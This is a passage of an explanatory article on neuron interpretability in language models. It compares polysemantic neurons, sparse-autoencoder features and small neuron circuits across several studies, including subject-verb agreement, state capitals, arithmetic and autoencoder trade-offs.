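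The small effect of the blind neurons counts against calling them polysemantic by the causal definition of Barez and colleagues. It doesn't show that they detect words. Showing that would require testing whether the model can still identify the word without them.

Later layers have to use context to determine which meaning applies, whether a neuron responds to both senses of "bank" or to both cats and cars. The causes differ, because both senses of "bank" enter the network as the same token and would activate the same neuron even if the layer had neurons to spare. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore claim only that such neurons are not evidence of superposition, and accept that they may be useful before the model resolves the word's meaning.

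### How much mixing is a miscount

Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. Among the pairs of inputs that activated the neurons flagged as mixed, about 57% shared a word. This figure applies only to ambiguous words, which their sentences feature by design, though a study they cite found that such words make up more than 80% of frequent English vocabulary.

Correcting the scores had a much smaller effect. When Ait Hou and Hwa lowered the score of each form detector by the amount they attributed to word form, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 no longer counted as mixed. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" and also to something unrelated remains mixed after the correction.

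Another correction finds and removes the directions in activation space that represent word form. Removing 20 of them lowered the lexical ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia 1B, and removing 50 made it negative. But the published figures contradict each other. With 20 directions removed in GPT-2, the similarity for shared words reportedly rose by 0.019 and the similarity for shared meanings fell by 0.054, which would widen the gap between them rather than close it.

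The features that sparse autoencoders learn have the same problem. Of those active for an ambiguous word, 18% to 36% responded about equally to both senses, depending on the model and layer. In GPT-2, a set of features four times as large did no better. Ait Hou and Hwa describe the features that respond to both senses as features for word forms. But one of their examples can hardly detect the form of any one word, because it responded to both senses of 232 words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs.

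Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found somewhat more favourable results in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They compared only the most active feature for each occurrence of a word in GPT-2 Small. For "space", the top feature in a sentence about astronauts promoted words such as "shuttle" and "gravity", while the top feature in a sentence about a gap between teeth promoted "occupied" and "vacated". From around the sixth layer on, different senses more often had different top features. This result needs careful interpretation because features that activate at random also differ between senses. The two studies are compatible if the strongest feature often changes with the word's sense while many weaker ones do not.

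### Choosing senses and editing facts

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether leaving out sense-blind neurons helps classifiers predict the senses of 20 ambiguous words from GPT-2's activations. Classifiers using the most selective quarter of neurons were 89.8% accurate, only 1.5 percentage points better than those using all neurons (88.3%). Classifiers using sense-blind neurons were 83.6% accurate.

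The classifiers did surprisingly well with neurons supposedly blind to the sense. Some of their accuracy may come from guessing the more common sense, but small differences in how each neuron responds to different senses can also add up, as in the earlier example of sports and business texts. A hundred independent neurons with an index of 0.3 would all count as blind, but together they could identify the sense about 93% of the time.

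The effect on model editing was also small. ROME changes a fact stored in a model by adjusting the weights of an MLP layer. Ait Hou and Hwa used it to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word, and measured how well the edit preserved the other sense. Restricting the edit to selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, while editing only blind neurons gave 0.512. The improvement was statistically significant, but the edit still disturbed the other sense.

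### Where the objection stops

Counts of mixed neurons are most prone to error when neurons respond to ambiguous words and an automatic method groups the texts by meaning. *NeuronScope* splits a neuron's explanations into parts and groups them by meaning, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature several descriptions. Such methods could count a detector for the word "bank" as two features, one for each meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether the strongest examples share a word, which is easy to do.

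The objection doesn't apply to neurons that respond to phrases with no word in common, such as the Pythia neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven", or to the image classifier's neuron for cats and cars. Such neurons could still track a single concept that people don't recognise. OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* mentions this possibility for neurons that GPT-4 couldn't explain. For example, a researcher who had never heard of entropy might find a neuron that responds to gases heating up and to different gases mixing, and conclude that it responds to two unrelated features.

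Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for such concepts. Their best example is a study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted concepts unfamiliar to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Researchers could also test a neuron by teaching people with inputs that activate it, then asking them to predict its response to a different kind of input. If the neuron tracks entropy, it should respond to a gas expanding into a vacuum, where nothing heats up or mixes. If it instead has separate features for heating and mixing, there is no reason to expect a response. Correct predictions would be good evidence for a single concept, but wrong ones would be weak evidence for separate features, because the concept might be too hard to learn.

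Separate routes into a neuron are weaker evidence that it mixes unrelated features, as with the dog-head neuron in InceptionV1. *PURE*, for example, splits one neuron in an image model into a part that responds to white spots on dark round objects and a part that responds to white spots on birds' wings, but both parts could represent the single concept "white spots".

A researcher could also examine how later layers use the neuron. If it tracks entropy, heating and mixing should have some of the same effects on the model's predictions, and raising the neuron's activation should produce those effects too. If it responds to unrelated features, later layers should use other neurons to tell them apart and respond differently to each. But a neuron for the word "bank" would look mixed by this test, because later layers have to treat money and rivers differently even though a single word activates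 the neuron.

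## Learned features and single neurons compared as units of explanation

One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues gave this neuron as an example of why neurons are poor units for explaining a network. They used a second network to find better units, called learned features. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that ordinary neurons in a much larger model work about as well as learned features for tracing how the model handles a task. The two papers address different questions about neurons, so their results don't contradict each other.

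### Rewriting a layer as learned features

The model that Bricken and colleagues studied has one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. Their second network was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. For a list of activations x, it first calculates how strongly each learned feature is present:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

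It then rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training sets the matrix Wₑ, the constants b and c, and the unit-length directions d to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂ plus an L1 penalty on the strengths, the same kind of penalty as in the copying network.

The penalty can favour directions that use several neurons. Suppose b is zero and neurons 1 and 2 are often active together, with activations (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder with one learned feature per neuron needs two features of strength 1, which add up to 2. A single learned feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) rebuilds the same activations with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

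There can be many more learned features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. Of these features, 168 were never active on 100 million examples and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million, so the researchers left them out of further analysis.

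One of the researchers rated neurons and learned features without knowing which was which. The rating covered how specific and consistent an explanation was and whether it fitted the words that the unit makes more likely. Many mixed neurons look clean at their strongest activations, so he judged examples from the whole range. Two other comparisons didn't depend on his judgement:

| Measure | Neurons | Learned features |
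|---|---|---|
| Median human rating (above 8 is quite interpretable) | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy of a language model at predicting, from an explanation, which tokens the unit promotes (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A rating of 0 means that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented. The ratings cover only 162 units, but the difference is large. For the last row, the researchers trained the same model again from different random weights and fitted a separate autoencoder to it. The learned features recurred more reliably than the neurons, so the features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

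### Arabic script without an Arabic neuron

One learned feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is highly active. Subtracting the feature from the layer's activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder that learned it had no information about the model's predictions.

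Bricken and colleagues then looked for a neuron that responds to Arabic script as the feature does. They searched the 20 examples that activate each neuron most strongly and found Arabic script in only one. The other examples for that neuron were 18 English texts and one in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was a tiny part of that mixture. A researcher who examined the 512 neurons one by one would probably miss the feature.

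The feature's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in size for 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative, so the feature lowers those activations. A random direction of length 1 in 512 dimensions would have about 12 coefficients that large. The Arabic feature is therefore more concentrated than a random direction but still far from a single neuron. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported a similar pattern after repeating the experiment on another one-layer model. Of the learned features, 4% needed only one neuron each, another 4% needed two to ten, and the remaining 92% were spread over many. Even so, a statistical test showed that the features line up with the neurons more than random directions would.

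Some of the structure in the learned features could come from the text rather than from what the model learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the model's weights and training another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. They found features for single tokens but couldn't interpret most of the others. The text alone therefore doesn't explain all the structure in the trained model's features.

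### Why clean neurons are hard to train

Before turning to autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to train models in which each neuron responded to only one feature. They made the activations sparser until only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a combination of neurons can no longer represent a feature, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

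They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. There are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, and each is always followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two:

| Neuron is on for | Average prediction loss | Average squared error |
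|---|---|---|
| A | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Language models train on the prediction loss, which is lower for the mixed neuron because vague information about all four contexts improves prediction more than exact information about one. The model doesn't recover A and B separately later. With squared error, the two solutions are equally good, so Bricken and colleagues hoped that an autoencoder trained on squared error would avoid this cause of mixing.

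### Small circuits for choosing a verb

Arora and colleagues asked how many units a researcher needs to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", although the nearest noun isn't the subject. For each of four kinds of sentence, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural versions to choose the units and 40 more to test them.

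Earlier comparisons mostly found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of learned features. But the "neurons" in those comparisons were the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, not its activations. In Llama, a matrix called the down-projection turns a layer's 14,336 activations into an output of 4,096 numbers. The nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis, but the output goes straight into the residual stream, which has none.

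The down-projection also spreads the effect of each neuron across several output coordinates. Suppose one neuron matters for the task and adds (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the stream. A circuit made of activations has to include one number for this neuron, while a circuit made of outputs has to include four. In the real model, one neuron can affect thousands of output coordinates. At equal performance, circuits made of activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of outputs.

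To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other units with their averages and compared the scores of the right and wrong verbs. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit. Let m be the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's, averaged over the test sentences. The following numbers are invented:

| What they replace with averages | m |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 |
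| Everything outside the circuit | 4.1 |
| Only the circuit | 0.7 |
| All units | 0.5 |

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves on its own, here (4.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. Completeness is the share that remains without the circuit, here (0.7 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.05. A lower completeness score is better, despite the name, and a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Both tests are necessary because models can have backup mechanisms. If either of two groups of neurons is enough to produce the correct verb, a circuit with only one group can be perfectly faithful, but the model will still produce the correct verb when that circuit is removed.

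Testing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to m, and kept the highest-scoring neurons. They first computed the scores with integrated gradients, a method that moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value for the singular sentence to its value for the plural one and measures how sensitive m is to the activation at each step. The score is the average sensitivity times the total change in activation. With these scores, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of learned features.

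They closed this gap with RelP, a method that another group developed at the same time. RelP calculates the sensitivities only once, in a simplified copy of the model. For example, Llama's nonlinearity multiplies its input z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats this factor as a constant. RelP also corrects for double counting. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its input, as in the gated MLPs built to store facts. If the sums are 3 and 2, their product is 6. The product's sensitivity to each sum equals the other sum, so multiplying each sum by its sensitivity and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP halves these contributions so that they add up to 6.

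With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete when tested on the original model. A circuit of learned features needed about as many units. The neurons also had the advantage of being exact, whereas an autoencoder leaves part of the activations unexplained. A circuit of learned features may have to include this remainder as an extra unit that nobody can interpret.

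The comparison has some limits. The autoencoders reconstructed MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream, so the experiment didn't test an autoencoder trained on the neurons themselves, like the one used for the one-layer model. The count of 200 also treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. The neurons don't do the task alone, because attention still moves information between words while the other neurons are held at their average values.

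The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections, but still needed about 100,000 connections to preserve 80% of the model's performance. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An earlier study of another model had found separate learned features for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The new circuit had 257 neurons. Each neuron already had descriptions that a language model had written by looking at texts that activate it. The researchers picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into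 six groups, which matched those of the earlier study:

| Group | Neurons | One of its neurons responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "Is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then steered each group, multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capital of a different state, as expected if these neurons carry the intermediate step. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

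One "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had a strong effect by itself. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by numbers from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This specific change fits the neuron's supposed role.

The neat division into groups is less certain. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so these neurons don't show how interpretable the other 234 are. The researchers had also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every task and at many positions. The multiplier could differ between groups, which makes it easier to find a change that fits each label.

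### One role in a task, several over all text

A neuron can respond to many things across all text and still play one role in a particular task. For example, the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would be unambiguous in a test containing only Korean and Japanese sentences. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons on text of every kind, where all four meanings occur, but Arora and colleagues tested theirs on sentences from a few templates, where most of a neuron's other meanings never come up.

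A small circuit can therefore consist entirely of mixed neurons. In the code with six features on four neurons, feature 1 gives the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and feature 2 gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Suppose a task contains only these two features and the model has to identify which one is present. Neuron 1 is always 1 and neuron 4 is always 0, so replacing them with their averages changes nothing. Neurons 2 and 3 form a perfect circuit, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Yet each of them carries three features, and the circuit leaves out neuron 1, which helps represent both features in the task.

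If this explains the results in Llama, the neurons' descriptions should often have little to do with their roles in the task, because the descriptions come from a much wider range of text. Arora and colleagues also studied 10,000 addition problems, where the roles are especially clear. They looked for neurons that contribute to the answer only when the sum has a particular last digit or tens digit:

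| Neuron | Contributes most when | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, number 10677 | The sum ends in 1 | "And" before lists |
| Layer 28, number 10436 | The sum ends in 7 | Years ending in 7, in texts about US presidents or history |
| Layer 24, number 8034 | The tens digit is 6 | History, notably Lyndon B. Johnson |
| Layer 27, number 13853 | The tens digit is 7 | Syntax errors in code |

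Neuron 10677 accounts for 2.4% of the scores of the model's top answers when the sum ends in 1 and 0.04% otherwise. This is unlikely to be a chance result of searching through many neurons, because Arora and colleagues found nothing close to it when they ran the same search for sums that leave a particular remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9.

The descriptions are consistent with these neurons having other roles elsewhere. Arora and colleagues note that the descriptions don't indicate the neurons' role in arithmetic, although a few hint at it. But a mismatch between a neuron's description and its arithmetic role doesn't prove that the neuron is polysemantic, because the description may be wrong or too narrow. Two other neurons in layer 21 also have descriptions about "and" in lists, although one contributes when the sum ends in 6 and the other depends on whether the sum is odd. Since these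 neurons have different roles but nearly the same description, the descriptions probably omit whatever distinguishes them.

The neuron for years ending in 7 may have a single meaning. The examples in its description split each year before the last digit, as in "201" and "7", and the neuron seems to be active on the first part. It may prepare the model to write a number ending in 7, whether that number is a year or a sum. The neuron for a tens digit of 6 might similarly prepare the model to write a 6, since Johnson was president in the 1960s. Both neurons look less mixed when we consider what they make the model write instead of what activates them.

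Arora and colleagues also looked at more examples for one of the agreement neurons, whose automatic description for positive activations mentions the Portuguese word "podem". They found that it activates positively on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "can" in Spanish and Portuguese, and negatively on plural subjects in English. Both involve the plural, which is relevant to subject-verb agreement, so the neuron may be faceted.

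Neurons like this one need two descriptions because neurons in a gated MLP can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In principle, features could therefore share such a neuron by using activations of opposite sign, as in the copying network. The neuron for sums ending in 7 contributes through negative activations, and its positive activations contribute somewhat more when the sum ends in 6.

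The capitals circuit gives evidence both for neurons with one meaning and for neurons with several uses. The description of neuron 8079 fits its role almost exactly, so this neuron may have much the same meaning everywhere. The neuron for words ending in "un" more likely has several uses, since "Austin" doesn't end in "un" and the neuron must also respond to something else.

So the reconciliation is plausible but not proven. A direct test would take all the neurons in a circuit, including those with unhelpful descriptions, and rate them as Bricken and colleagues did, on ordinary text over the whole range of their activations. If most are mixed, the difference in the range of text would explain both results. If most are clean, something else must differ between the models. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, which the one-layer model lacks, may hold more features without making the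 activations less sparse.

### Where autoencoders fall short

Learned features are cleaner than neurons on ordinary text, but they don't capture everything the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with a version that an autoencoder rebuilt from 4,096 learned features, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from the layer. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Such autoencoders take a lot of compute for larger models. With 100 features per neuron, an autoencoder for a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion weights.

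The learned features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. It can reveal real distinctions, since nobody had expected the model to recognise text hidden in base64. But it also means that we can't find out how many features a layer has simply by counting the ones an autoencoder learns. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

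Learned features are not all monosemantic either. Some respond to both senses of an ambiguous word, and the Arabic feature was much less specific at low activations. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, a May 2026 preprint by Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, gives a reason to expect such mixing even from an optimal autoencoder. It compares three quantities. The rate is the average number of active learned features, the distortion is the average squared error, and the polysemanticity measures how far the learned directions are from the true ones. The measure for each learned direction is 1 − cos² of the angle between it and the true direction that fits it best. A perfect match gives 0, and a direction halfway between two true features at right angles gives 0.5.

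The cause of the mixing is that some features often occur together. For example, suppose thunder and lightning are both present in 10% of texts, each is present alone in 2%, and opera is present in 5%, always without the others. Each true feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and their directions are at right angles, so leaving one out costs an error of 1. An autoencoder with room for only two learned features has these options, among others:

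| Learned features | Distortion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder; lightning | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Thunder; opera | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Thunder and lightning combined; opera | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The mixed autoencoder has the smallest error and uses the fewest active features. It is wrong only when thunder or lightning occurs alone, which happens in 4% of texts. For the two clean autoencoders, distortion (error) and rate (active features) add up to 0.29, the average number of true features present. Mencattini and colleagues prove that this sum is the same for every clean autoencoder under their assumptions, so a clean one can reduce its error only by using more active features. The mixed autoencoder has a lower sum, 0.19.

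Giving an autoencoder more learned features doesn't always help it separate concepts. Suppose it can have three features but only one may be active at a time. With separate features for thunder, lightning and opera, it has to leave out either thunder or lightning whenever both are present, which gives an error of 0.10. With one feature for thunder and lightning together, one for thunder alone and one for opera, the error is only 0.02. To learn a separate feature for each concept, the autoencoder needs enough features and must be able to use several at once, which the penalty on feature strengths discourages.

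Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that whether an autoencoder combines features depends on how often they occur together, not on how strongly they are correlated. In a layer with too few neurons, by contrast, features share neurons most easily when they rarely occur together, like Korean text and HTTP requests. An autoencoder can therefore separate features that share a neuron and still combine others that the network keeps apart. A learned feature for thunder and lightning may be less misleading than a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, because a person could label the feature "thunderstorm". But the calculation depends only on probabilities, so an autoencoder could also combine things that occur together without sharing a meaning, such as a programming language and the licence text at the top of its files.

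The proofs cover only idealised autoencoders whose learned features are exact sums of all-or-nothing true features. In experiments with 20 artificial features, small trained autoencoders showed the same trade-off, in which cleaner learned features came with more error or more activity. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a real language model's autoencoder has this cause, because that would require knowing the model's true features.

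Mencattini and colleagues tried to work around this by testing nine common measures of autoencoder quality. They reasoned that an autoencoder with both a lower rate and a lower distortion than another should be more mixed, and checked how often each measure agreed with that ordering. For one type of autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma, a score based on a language model's descriptions of learned features disagreed for 89% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. The best measure disagreed for 35%.

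This is weaker evidence about the measures than it seems. The theory describes the cleanest autoencoder possible at a given rate and distortion, and trained autoencoders may fall well short of that. A badly trained autoencoder could have more active features, larger errors and more mixing than another. Even a perfectly accurate measure of mixing would then count as disagreeing with the theory.
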